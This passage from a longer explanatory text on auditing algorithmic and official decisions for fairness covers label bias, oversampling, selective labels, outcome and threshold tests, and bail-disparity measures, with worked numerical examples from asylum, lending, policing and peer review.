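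A simpler method in the same family shows how this works. Suppose recall is 80% overall, and true recall typically varies between groups by about 5 points. If a group has 6 grants and the model finds 3, the measured recall is 50%, but chance could easily explain the difference. Weighting the group's measured recall and the overall recall by their reliability gives an estimate of 77%. If the model found 300 of 600 grants, the same calculation would give 53%.

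Herlihy and colleagues tested their method on the diabetes records, a dataset of speech-recognition errors and partly simulated data. It was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's figure separately, particularly for small groups, and did better than several more sophisticated methods. Testing statistically how well simpler versions of the regression fit can help show whether the differences follow one characteristic, such as age, or arise only in particular combinations of characteristics.

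The regression improves accuracy on average because most small groups resemble related groups. But if officials or a model treat one small group exceptionally badly, the regression will pull that group's figure towards the others and understate the problem. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore also report the raw counts, and read the files when a tiny group's figure is surprising.

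### Rare grants and oversampling

When grants are rare, a model that uses a threshold of 0.5 may predict very few of them. Developers often respond by oversampling the granted claims until they are as common as refusals in the training data. If oversampling makes grants k times as common relative to refusals, it also multiplies the odds implied by each score by k.

In the following example, officials granted 31% of all claims, so balancing the data multiplies the odds by 69/31, or about 2.2.

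| Original score | Score after oversampling | Group A: claims | Group A: granted | Group B: claims | Group B: granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 400 | 40 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 300 | 210 | 100 | 70 |

Keeping the threshold at 0.5 after balancing has the same effect as lowering it to 0.31, the overall grant rate, on the original scores. For example, a claim that originally scored 0.4 scores above 0.5 after balancing, so the model predicts a grant.

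| | Original data: group A | Original data: group B | Oversampled: group A | Oversampled: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 57% | 28% | 89% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 4% | 43% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 79% | 69% | 73% |

The recall gap falls from 29 points to 13, although the officials' decisions and the information in the files are the same. Two auditors could therefore report very different gaps from the same records if only one of them balanced the training data. Oversampling may also explain why the random forest in the Canadian refugee study correctly predicted most of the grants to women but was less accurate than predicting refusal for every woman. Auditors can avoid relying on one arbitrary threshold by reporting recall and false positive rates at several thresholds.

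If the model can use group membership, balancing each group separately gives each group its own threshold, equal to that group's grant rate (37% in group A and 25% in group B). Two claims from different groups can then get different predictions even if they had the same original score.

Copying records to enlarge a small sample adds no evidence. If an auditor copies 40 granted claims until there are 160 and calculates the margin of error from all 160, the margin will appear to fall from 11 points to 5.5. If the auditor copies records before splitting the data into training and test sets, the same claim can appear in both, and the model may be tested partly on cases it was trained on.

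### When a group is rare in the training data

Too few training examples from one group can cause a real gap between groups, whereas a small test sample makes the measured gap uncertain. Suppose officials decide every claim correctly, and genuine claimants usually have police reports in group A and letters from village elders in group B. If the training data include 9,900 claims from group A and 100 from group B, the model may learn to recognize genuine claims from police reports but have too few examples to do the same with letters. Recall might then be 85% in group A and 45% in group B. Testing the model on thousands more claims from group B would measure this gap more precisely without reducing it.

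An auditor can check this explanation by retraining the model with only 100 claims from group A. If recall for group A then falls to a similar level, the shortage of examples is a likely cause. The auditor can also add claims from group B in stages and see whether recall for group B rises.

As with the missing documents, the gap is not evidence against the officials. But an agency that replaced the officials with the model would introduce an unfairness that was not in the decisions used to train the model.

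If the file contains the letters but the algorithm was trained on too few of them, more claims from group B would help. If the file leaves out the letters, more claims will not help, and the agency needs to collect more facts about each one. Reich calls collecting more facts "affirmative information" and contrasts it with lowering the threshold for the disadvantaged group. In her lending example, when lenders were selective, better data on the disadvantaged group could raise the chance that its creditworthy members got loans and also increase the lender's return.

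## When the recorded decisions are unfair or the outcomes only partly seen

Better features and larger samples help a model match the recorded decisions, but they cannot correct the unfair ones. How much wrongful refusals distort recall depends on how many there were and what the model predicts for them.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 recorded grants, and the model predicts 80 of them in each group. Its recall against the record is 80% in both. Now suppose officials wrongly refused another 50 claims in group B, and the model predicts a grant for 10 of these. It then predicts 90 of the 150 grants that group B deserved, so its recall against merit there is 60%. If officials made no mistakes in group A, recall against merit there is still 80%, and the record does not show the 20-point gap between the groups.

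An auditor won't know how many claims officials wrongly refused, but can repeat the calculation for several numbers. This is a simple sensitivity analysis.

| Claims wrongly refused in group B | Recall if the model would grant none of them | Recall if it would grant a fifth | Recall if it would grant all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 75% | 82% |
| 25 | 64% | 68% | 84% |
| 50 | 53% | 60% | 87% |

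If officials wrongly refused h claims and the model would grant k of them, its recall against merit is (80 + k) / (100 + h). This falls below 80% if the model would grant fewer than 80% of the wrongly refused claims. That is likely when the model was trained on the same officials' decisions, because it will have learned to refuse similar claims.

The auditor can narrow the range by looking at the model's predictions for refused claims. If the model predicted a grant for only 15 of group B's refused claims, k is at most 15, and the highest possible recall in the bottom row falls from 87% to 63%.

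The same calculation can start from a gap and find how many wrongly refused claims would create it. If the model would grant a fifth of the wrongly refused claims, 20 such claims are enough to create a 10-point gap. If officials refused 900 group B claims, those 20 are about 2% of the refusals. An auditor who cannot rule out a 2% error rate in those refusals therefore cannot treat equal recall against the record as good evidence of equal recall against merit.

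Wrong labels also damage models trained on them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and trained models on the result. Changing the labels affected equal opportunity considerably more than reducing the group's share of the data did, and changing even a fifth of the positive labels could have a sizeable effect.

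### Arrests as a record of offending

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) formalises this analysis for criminal risk scores, where "positive" means reoffending. These scores use rearrest as the label, and Chouldechova had already warned that rearrest data miss undetected crimes, perhaps more often for one race than another. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police are more than twice as likely to arrest black people for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

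The paper calls people who reoffend without being caught "hidden recidivists". To simplify the algebra, it assumes that police never arrest an innocent person and that all hidden recidivists are white. The number of hidden recidivists can represent how much more often white reoffenders escape arrest than black ones do, so the second assumption doesn't require that every black reoffender is caught.

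Let p be the share of white defendants whom police rearrested, q the share who were both rearrested and rated high risk, and α the share who are hidden recidivists. True recall for white defendants must then be between

q / (p + α) and (q + α) / (p + α).

The lower limit applies if the tool rated every hidden recidivist low risk, and the upper limit if it rated them all high risk. These cases correspond to the "none" and "all" columns in the table above.

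Fogliato and colleagues applied this to the COMPAS data from Florida. Setting α to 12% makes the true reoffending rates equal across races, but the racial disparities in error rates then grew for most ways of dividing the hidden recidivists between high and low ratings. The disparities should have shrunk or disappeared if, as one popular view of the COMPAS dispute has it, error rates differed by race only because rearrest rates did.

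COMPAS gave a high-risk rating to 52% of the white defendants whom police rearrested (its recall) and to 23% of those whom they did not (its false positive rate). Both figures were higher for black defendants. Counting hidden white recidivists, who reoffended but were not rearrested, as reoffenders raises white recall only if COMPAS rated more than 52% of them high risk, and raises the white false positive rate only if it rated fewer than 23% of them high risk. Both cannot be true, so at least one of the racial gaps is wider in reality than in the data.

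Very small errors can also reverse the result of a calibration test. COMPAS passed a test of whether black and white defendants with the same score had the same rearrest rate. It would fail with just 20 hidden recidivists, if all were at level 8 on the ten-level scale. If they could make up no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any level, 30 would be enough. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the arrangement that would overturn the result with the fewest people.

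The second dataset came from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission and covered people sentenced from 2004 to 2006. The researchers built their own risk score and tested it on 55,031 people. White offenders were rearrested less often than black offenders with the same score, so the score failed the calibration test and appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. But the discrepancy could disappear if 1,001 white offenders had reoffended without being rearrested, which is only 6.9% of white reoffenders. An agency that lowered white offenders' scores in response might therefore be correcting an error that did not exist and increasing the racial disparity in sentences.

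These conclusions require few assumptions, but the ranges can be too wide to be useful. One example is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. The measured AUC for white defendants in the COMPAS data was about 0.69. With α at 12%, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, hardly better than guessing, to 0.84.

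### Changing the assumptions

In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of analysis. The analyst draws a diagram of what influences what, sets a limit on the share of labels that may be wrong, and adds any other assumptions. Software then finds the lowest and highest values the fairness metric could take across all causal models that fit the data and these assumptions.

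The software reproduced the COMPAS ranges from Fogliato and colleagues. The researchers then assumed that, among people who reoffended, the chance of a wrong label did not depend on their features. This assumption greatly narrowed the ranges for some metrics and determined recall exactly. The asylum example shows why it determines recall. If the 50 wrongly refused claims were a random selection of group B's deserving claims, the model would grant about 80% of them, as it does for the recorded grants, so recall against merit would also be about 80% (120 of 150).

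A model's recall measured against the recorded decisions equals its recall measured against merit if officials' only mistake is to refuse deserving claims at random within each group. But wrongful refusals are unlikely to be random. They may be concentrated in one office or among claimants without documents, and the model can learn either pattern. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

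They also trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, a standard benchmark dataset. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing from the data, the true disparity could be as large as the metric allows. This is again a worst case, but it means that the audit result rules out almost nothing without further assumptions.

Such problems are common. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed benchmark datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods. They judged that 69% had proxy labels, 85% had selection bias, and 85% were affected by policies that influence the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

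Across the benchmarks, demographic parity was least sensitive to these problems and predictive parity (equal precision) was most sensitive. Demographic parity uses only predictions and group membership, so wrong labels cannot affect it, but it also ignores merit.

### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy label can be useful without being perfectly accurate. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) examine when a fairness test on a proxy is informative about the outcome that matters. Their main example is an American programme that offered extra care to patients with high predicted medical spending. The spending predictions were accurate for both black and white patients. But black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant less was spent on them for the same level of need.

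A proxy that results from the true outcome is called unbiased if it does not depend on group once the true outcome is known. For asylum, this means that officials grant deserving claims at the same rate in both groups, and also grant undeserving claims at the same rate in both groups. An auditor who assumes that recorded decisions are an unbiased proxy therefore assumes most of what the audit was supposed to find out.

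The paper focuses on sufficiency, which requires that a given score mean the same chance of the outcome in every group. If a score fails this test on an unbiased proxy of this kind, it also fails for the true outcome. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. If the proxy is biased, then under some additional assumptions a score that passes for the proxy must fail for the true outcome. This happened in the earlier example in which a developer retrained a model on prejudiced decisions and got perfectly calibrated scores.

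Testing a model on new cases cannot show whether its proxy is good, because the true outcome is also missing from those cases. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one proxy and checking whether it also predicts others. A child welfare agency, for example, may record confirmed allegations, new referrals, foster placements and hospital visits. Agreement among the proxies is reassuring only if they do not share a bias. In asylum cases, for instance, a refusal and a failed appeal may both rest on the same unfair finding about credibility.

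They also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. The analyst imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying. For example, a model that perfectly predicted asylum decisions would reproduce every wrongful refusal.

### Estimating the decisions people deserved

A sensitivity analysis gives a range of answers, whereas Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to get a single answer by making stronger assumptions. They define the "desert decision" as the one a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities, close to what we have called merit. Nobody observes it, but under three assumptions an analyst can estimate how often people with given features deserve the favourable decision, and how often they are denied it.

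Let group A be the advantaged group and group B the disadvantaged one. The assumptions are:

1. People with the same relevant recorded features are equally likely to deserve the favourable decision, whatever their group.
2. Decision-makers never favour an undeserving person from group B and never reject a deserving person from group A.
3. One recorded feature helps predict who is deserving but has no effect on how often decision-makers treat people unfairly.

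There are then four unknowns for people who are otherwise alike. Two are the shares who are deserving with and without the feature in assumption 3, which we can call t₁ and t₀. The others are a, the share of deserving people in group B who are rejected, and b, the share of undeserving people in group A who are accepted. The acceptance rates are

group B: t × (1 − a)

group A: t + (1 − t) × b,

where t is t₁ or t₀. This gives four equations, one for each group with and without the feature.

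Suppose the feature in an asylum case is a medical report. Officials grant 10% of group B's claims without a report and 30% with one. For group A, the rates are 40% and 70%. Group B's grant rate triples with a report while a stays the same, so t₁ must be three times t₀. Group A's refusal rate halves, from 60% to 30%, so the undeserving share must also halve. Only t₀ = 20% and t₁ = 60% fit both groups' rates. Officials therefore refuse half of group B's deserving claims and grant a quarter of group A's undeserving ones. If the groups are the same size and half of each has a report, 17.5% of all decisions are wrong.

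### Testing the second assumption

The second assumption fixes the direction of unfairness in advance, so the data determine only its size. If group B had higher grant rates than otherwise similar people in group A, the result would show only that at least one assumption was false, not that group A faced discrimination. The analyst could swap the groups, but would then be choosing the direction after seeing the data.

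The assumption also rules out ordinary mistakes, so it is unlikely to hold for any tribunal. In asylum cases, it means that officials never disbelieve an honest claimant from the advantaged group and never believe a dishonest one from the other group.

Suppose officials also grant 10% of group B's undeserving claims. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this case. The four grant rates stay the same, but most of the answers change.

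| | Second assumption holds | Officials grant 10% of group B's undeserving claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving claims, without a report | 20% | 0% |
| Deserving claims, with a report | 60% | 50% |
| Group B's deserving claims that officials refused | 50% | 50% |
| Group A's undeserving claims that officials granted | 25% | 40% |
| All decisions that were wrong | 17.5% | 25% |

The data fit both columns equally well. In the first, a fifth of the claims without a report deserved asylum, and in the second none did.

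Zhang and colleagues tested violations of this kind in simulations. When the assumption held, their 95% interval for the share of wrong decisions included the true figure about 95% of the time. When decision-makers made each of the mistakes it rules out 10% of the time, the interval included the true figure only 85% of the time with 2,000 cases and 84% with 4,000. More data did not help because the error came from the violated assumption rather than from chance.

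The simulations also show why predicting the recorded decisions well can be the wrong goal. With 2,000 cases and all three assumptions satisfied, an ordinary model had an AUC of 0.77 for the recorded decisions but only 0.60 for the deserved ones. The new method had an AUC of 0.60 for the recorded decisions and 0.80 for the deserved ones.

### The résumé data

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to a well-known experiment in which the experimenters sent employers 4,870 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned black- or white-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. For the third assumption, Zhang and colleagues used the quality category that the experimenters had given each résumé.

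They estimated that 1.61% of employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones, with a 95% interval from 0.85% to 2.36%. This figure is half the 3.2-percentage-point difference in callback rates. Under the first two assumptions, that difference equals the share of black applicants wrongly rejected plus the share of white applicants wrongly called back. Each group had half the résumés, so the share of all decisions that were wrong is half the difference. If employers also made mistakes in the opposite direction, the true share would be higher, so 1.6% is better read as a minimum.

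The third assumption also makes it possible to estimate which kind of unfairness caused the gap. The estimated rate of undeserved callbacks for white applicants was close to zero for almost every résumé. The estimated rate at which employers rejected deserving black applicants was also near zero for many résumés, but around 60% for a cluster of about 100 to 200, nearly all for sales representative jobs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact may leave more room for discrimination.

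This finding is less secure than the callback gap. The paper defends the third assumption by pointing out that employers never saw the quality category. But they did see the experience, honours and skills that made a résumé better, or quality could not have affected callbacks. If employers read black applicants' résumés less carefully, they would overlook good qualifications more often. Unfairness would then depend on quality, and the third assumption would be false. The paper reports that its results were fairly stable under mild or moderate violations of the assumptions but could change substantially under severe ones.

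The first assumption is plausible in this experiment because the names were random. It would be much harder to defend for asylum records, where one group may have stronger testimony that is not recorded in the file. The method would then count the effect of that testimony as unfairness, which is omitted-variable bias again.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Sometimes the label records an event rather than an opinion, but the decision determines who has a label. These are called selective labels. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

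Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan. The last two rows below contain facts that the bank cannot observe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 270 |
| Rejected but would have repaid | 100 | 350 |
| Bank's recall against merit | 84% (540 of 640) | 44% (270 of 620) |

Among approved borrowers, 90% of each group repaid, so the bank appears to treat the groups alike. Calculating the bank's recall from these borrowers alone is useless, because the bank approved all of them, so recall is 100% by definition. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove more generally that the gap in equal opportunity among accepted people is always zero.

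One proposal is imputation, which means using a model to predict the missing outcomes. Suppose the model correctly predicts that 100 of group A's rejected applicants would have repaid, but predicts only 210 for group B when the true number is 350. Group B's estimated recall is then 270 of 480, or 56%, and the gap in recall between the groups appears to be 28 points when it is actually 41.

Valdrighi and colleagues show how such errors affect the fairness estimate. The error in the estimated share of a group that would repay is the group's rejection rate multiplied by the model's average error on rejected people. In group B this is 0.7 × −20 points = −14 points, so the estimated share is 48% when the true share is 62%. A group that the bank rejects more often therefore needs more accurate predictions, even though the model has fewer approved borrowers to learn from.

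The model's error on rejected people is also unobserved, so the researchers estimate a limit on it by giving more weight to accepted people who resemble those who were rejected. Their algorithm also accepts some people partly to learn more about applicants like them. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair and effective as an algorithm given every outcome. But the theory assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features and chance. That assumption would fail if, for example, a loan officer based a decision partly on something they noticed in an interview but didn't record.

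Statisticians describe outcomes as missing at random if, among people with the same recorded features, those with and without a recorded outcome are alike on average. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses this assumption to evaluate a model in a new population where no outcomes are available. It builds on "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of who has a recorded outcome, and can typically tolerate an error in one of them. Like the frisk estimates, these methods fail if an unrecorded feature influenced both the decision and the outcome. (Where cases go to officials at random, the more lenient officials can reveal some outcomes that stricter ones would have left unseen.)

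The alternative is to calculate bounds without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. In the loan example, anywhere from none to all 700 of group B's rejected applicants might have repaid, so the bank's recall for group B is between 28% and 100%. For group A, it is between 57% and 100%. Because these ranges overlap, the data do not show which group has the higher recall. Assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones raises group B's lower limit only to 30%.

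Bounds can still support a useful decision. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an agency could replace its algorithm with a better one. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates between groups. They test whether the current algorithm could be among the best available under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

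This is relevant to American employment law, under which a practice that disadvantages a group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. But the result does not cover gaps in recall, because the fairness measure does not take into account who deserved to be accepted. The work is still theoretical, and software and applications to real data are in preparation.

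Asylum lacks a revealing later outcome even for the accepted cases, so an auditor has no confirmed cases from which to impute the rest.

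## Using later outcomes as the standard

Some decisions have a legal aim that auditors can check against later events. For example, they can see whether a police search of a car found drugs or weapons, or whether a defendant released before trial returned to court without a new arrest. They can use these outcomes as the reference standard instead of an official's opinion, but the outcomes are available only for people who were searched or released (the problem of selective labels).

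### Becker's outcome test

Suppose a bank approves a smaller share of loan applicants from group B than from group A. Researchers call a comparison of decision rates like this a benchmark test. It proves little about bias by itself, because a smaller share of applicants in group B may be able to repay.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking instead at what happened to the loans the bank approved. If the bank applies one standard to everyone, he argued, approved borrowers from both groups should repay equally often. If those from group B repay more often, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. This comparison is called the outcome test. For police searches the direction is reversed, because people want to avoid being searched. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers have probably searched that group on weaker suspicion.

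The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to know what the bank or the officer knew about each person. But Becker's argument holds only for people at the margin, such as borrowers the bank barely approved. The data give an average outcome for all approved borrowers, most of whom may have been well above the bank's cutoff. This average can differ between groups even when the cutoff is the same, a problem known as inframarginality.

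Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can easily tell low-risk drivers from high-risk ones, and they search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches find contraband 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. An auditor using the outcome test would conclude that the officers were biased against black drivers, although the officers used the same threshold for everyone.

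This can also happen when the probabilities do not fall into separate types. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, draw two smooth, overlapping distributions of the chance of repaying a loan. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Among those who get loans, 71% of one group and 64% of the other repay, because the first group has more applicants far above the cutoff. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank held the first group to a higher standard.

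Inframarginality can also hide discrimination. Suppose half of each group's applicants have a 55% chance of repaying. The other half have a 95% chance in group A and a 65% chance in group B. The bank approves everyone in group A but rejects the applicants in group B who have a 55% chance. Approved borrowers repay 75% of the time in group A and 65% in group B, so the outcome test would suggest that the bank had favoured group B.

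### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues tried to solve the problem by estimating the thresholds directly. In their threshold test, an officer judges the probability that a stopped driver has contraband and searches if it exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department. The search rate is the share of stopped drivers whose probability is above the threshold. The hit rate, meaning the share of searches that find contraband, is the average probability among those drivers. A lower threshold for one race counts as discrimination against drivers of that race.

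Search rates and hit rates alone do not determine the thresholds. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In one situation, officers are harsher on red drivers, as these rates suggest, with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue. In the other, the thresholds are 30% and 25%, so officers are harsher on blue drivers. Their searches of blue drivers still succeed more often because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart.

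The model therefore needs further assumptions. Each race in each department has three unknowns (the threshold, the average probability of contraband and how widely the probabilities vary) but only two observed rates. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The researchers assumed that each distribution of probabilities combines an effect of race, which is the same in every department, with an effect of the department, which is the same for every race. This cuts the unknowns to 606. The model also draws the estimates for small departments towards the average.

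They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14% to 16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3% to 10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5% to 8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11% to 16%) |

For Asian drivers, the hit rate suggested discrimination but the search rate did not, and the estimated search threshold was close to that for white drivers. For black drivers, the benchmark test (search rates) and the outcome test (hit rates) both indicated discrimination in 57 departments and gave conflicting results in 42. In the remaining department, both tests indicated discrimination against white drivers. Yet the estimated threshold was lower for black drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

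The tests give conflicting results in Raleigh, among other places. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of black drivers and 13% of those of white drivers. On the outcome test alone, officers seem to have discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test suggests they discriminated against black drivers, with search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. A plausible explanation is that officers more often saw suspected contraband before searching black drivers, and such searches have a high success rate. Simoiu and colleagues accept that it is hard to be certain which test is right.

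Several checks supported their statewide result. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the thresholds hardly differed between days. When they counted only searches based on probable cause, which requires stronger evidence, the thresholds rose but stayed lower for black (8%) and Hispanic (21%) drivers than for white (40%) and Asian (38%) drivers. The model also reproduced the observed search and hit rates well, but this is weaker support than it seems because different thresholds can produce the same rates.

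Officers might also have had legitimate reasons to vary their thresholds. For example, they might have accepted a lower chance of success when they suspected a more serious offence, and the records do not show which offence they suspected.

Pierson (2020) used a similar model to study who got tested for COVID-19 in Indiana, in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*. A test was a benefit, so a higher threshold was a disadvantage here. She estimated that Black and Hispanic people generally had to be more likely to be infected than white people in the same county before they got a test. About half of the tests in a typical county had no record of ethnicity, but the conclusion held under three ways of processing the data.

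### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test depends on the exact form of the model. Their alternative, the robust outcome test, uses only each group's decision rate and success rate. It indicates discrimination against group B only if the bank approves group B less often and group B's approved borrowers repay more often.

They proved that this conclusion must be correct under a monotonicity condition. Group B's share of the applicants with a given chance of repaying, based on what the bank knows, must either never rise or never fall as that chance increases. The calibrated score in the section on case mix meets the condition, since group B's share of the claims fell from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20% as the score rose.

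The condition implies that, at every cutoff, one group has at least as large a share of applicants above the cutoff as the other, and those applicants repay at least as often on average. Suppose the bank sets group B's cutoff no higher than group A's.

- If group B is the stronger group, the bank must approve it at least as often as group A. This would be true with equal cutoffs, and a lower cutoff for group B can only raise its approval rate.
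- If group B is the weaker group, its approved borrowers cannot repay more often than group A's. This would be true with equal cutoffs, and a lower cutoff for group B can only add weaker borrowers.

In neither case can group B have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. If the data show both, the auditor can conclude that the bank demanded more of group B, without knowing which group is stronger.

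The calibrated scores show how the test works in practice. Treat each score as an applicant's chance of repaying, and compare three lending rules.

| Cutoff | Group A: approved | Group B: approved | Group A: repaid | Group B: repaid | Result of the robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both groups | 70% | 30% | 71% | 67% | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B | 70% | 10% | 71% | 80% | Discrimination against B |
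| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 40% | 30% | 80% | 67% | Inconclusive |

The test gives the right result for the first two rules. Under the third, the bank discriminates against group A, but the test misses it because group A has so many strong applicants that it still gets more loans. In simulations by Gaebler and Goel, the test detected discrimination less often when base rates differed more.

The test can give a wrong answer if the condition fails. In another of their examples, a bank uses a 50% cutoff for everyone and approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other. Among approved borrowers, 62% of the first group and 67% of the second repay. The test would indicate discrimination against the second group, although there is none. The bank can tell good and bad applicants apart more easily in the second group, so more of that group's applicants have very high or very low chances of repaying. The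 example of blue drivers facing a lower threshold has the same cause.

Gaebler and Goel tested whether the condition is realistic by estimating risks in data on online loans, law students taking the bar exam, criminal defendants and police stops. It held approximately in all four, and in simulations based on these data, small violations rarely led to wrong conclusions. But Gaebler and Goel could estimate risk only from recorded information, and some outcomes were missing. The condition could still fail if a bank or an officer had much better unrecorded information about one group.

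They also gave a more general version of the theorem that does not assume a strict cutoff. It requires only that officials are more likely to approve people with better chances, and that they respond to risk in a similar way in both groups.

### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. Here, a higher search rate together with a lower hit rate for a group indicates discrimination against that group. They found this pattern for Black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32, both compared with white people.

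Nearly all the other results were inconclusive, which does not clear those agencies of discrimination. An agency that did not discriminate would usually get an inconclusive result, but so would one whose discrimination was too small to reverse the effect of different base rates. The outcome test alone would have suggested that officers in about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given earlier research on policing.

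The result for an agency depends on the direction of two differences, so chance can affect it if the agency made few searches. The test does not measure how large the discrimination was, and it covers only the decision to search someone, not the earlier decision to stop them.

### Papers that a conference rejected

Unlike a bank, a scientific conference can find out what happened to the papers it rejected. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) used this to extend the robust test. They studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair decides the unclear cases.

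The researchers examined 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. Among papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those with one. The gap was 3.4 points when the authors had posted the paper publicly before the decision, which could have let a chair identify them, and 0.2 points when they had not.

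If chairs demanded more of less prestigious authors, the papers they accepted from those authors should later do better than other accepted papers. The papers they rejected from those authors should also do better than other rejected papers, because a stricter standard turns away some good work. The researchers tested both predictions with measures such as citations, novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared. They repeated the tests for authors' gender and country. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 27 comparisons gave evidence that chairs held the less favoured group to a higher standard.

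Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this does not exonerate the chairs. A chair who recognised the authors might have used their institution as a sign of quality, which economists call statistical discrimination. If the sign was accurate, borderline papers from both groups would do equally well later, and an outcome test would find no bias. The chair would still have broken the double-blind review rule against using the authors' identity.

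Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since famous institutions can attract them for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for authors' earlier citations. If the adjustment was too small, papers by less prestigious authors would look weaker than they were, which could hide that they were held to a higher standard.

### Comparing defendants with the same outcome

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) developed a measure that includes statistical discrimination. Bail judges are supposed to release most defendants before trial while limiting the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. The researchers compared the rates at which a judge released white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way after release.

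Call a defendant "risky" if they would commit misconduct when released, and "safe" if they would not. Let m be the share of all defendants who are risky. The measure for each judge is

disparity = (1 − m) × (gap in release rates among safe defendants) + m × (gap in release rates among risky defendants),

where each gap is the white release rate minus the Black release rate. Arnold and colleagues chose these weights because judges do not know who is risky. The result is the gap to expect in a mixed pool of defendants.

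If merit means being safe, the release rate among safe defendants is the judge's recall against merit. The gap between groups in that rate is therefore the equal-opportunity gap, measured against an outcome instead of a recorded decision. The gap in release rates among risky defendants is a difference in false positive rates. If these two gaps run in opposite directions, they can cancel in a weighted average. With m at 40%, for example, a 5-point gap in favour of white defendants among the safe would cancel a 7.5-point gap in favour of Black defendants among the risky.

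### Why judges' raw gaps mislead

The disparity is not the same as the raw gap in release rates. Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B are risky, and a judge releases 80% of safe defendants and 50% of risky ones in both groups. The release rates are

Group A: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Group B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

The raw gap is 6 points, but the judge treats equally risky people alike. The table compares this judge with two others who have the same mix of defendants.

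| | Safe defendants released | Risky defendants released | Release rates, A and B | Raw gap | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 50% | 74% and 68% | 6 points | None |
| Judge 2 | 90% | 40% | 80% and 70% | 10 points | None |
| Judge 3 | 80% in A, 77% in B | 50% in A, 47% in B | 74% and 65% | 9 points | 3 points |

Judge 2 has the largest raw gap because this judge is best at telling safe defendants from risky ones, and more of the risky ones are in group B. A court that disciplined judges for their raw gaps would start with Judge 2, although only Judge 3 discriminates.

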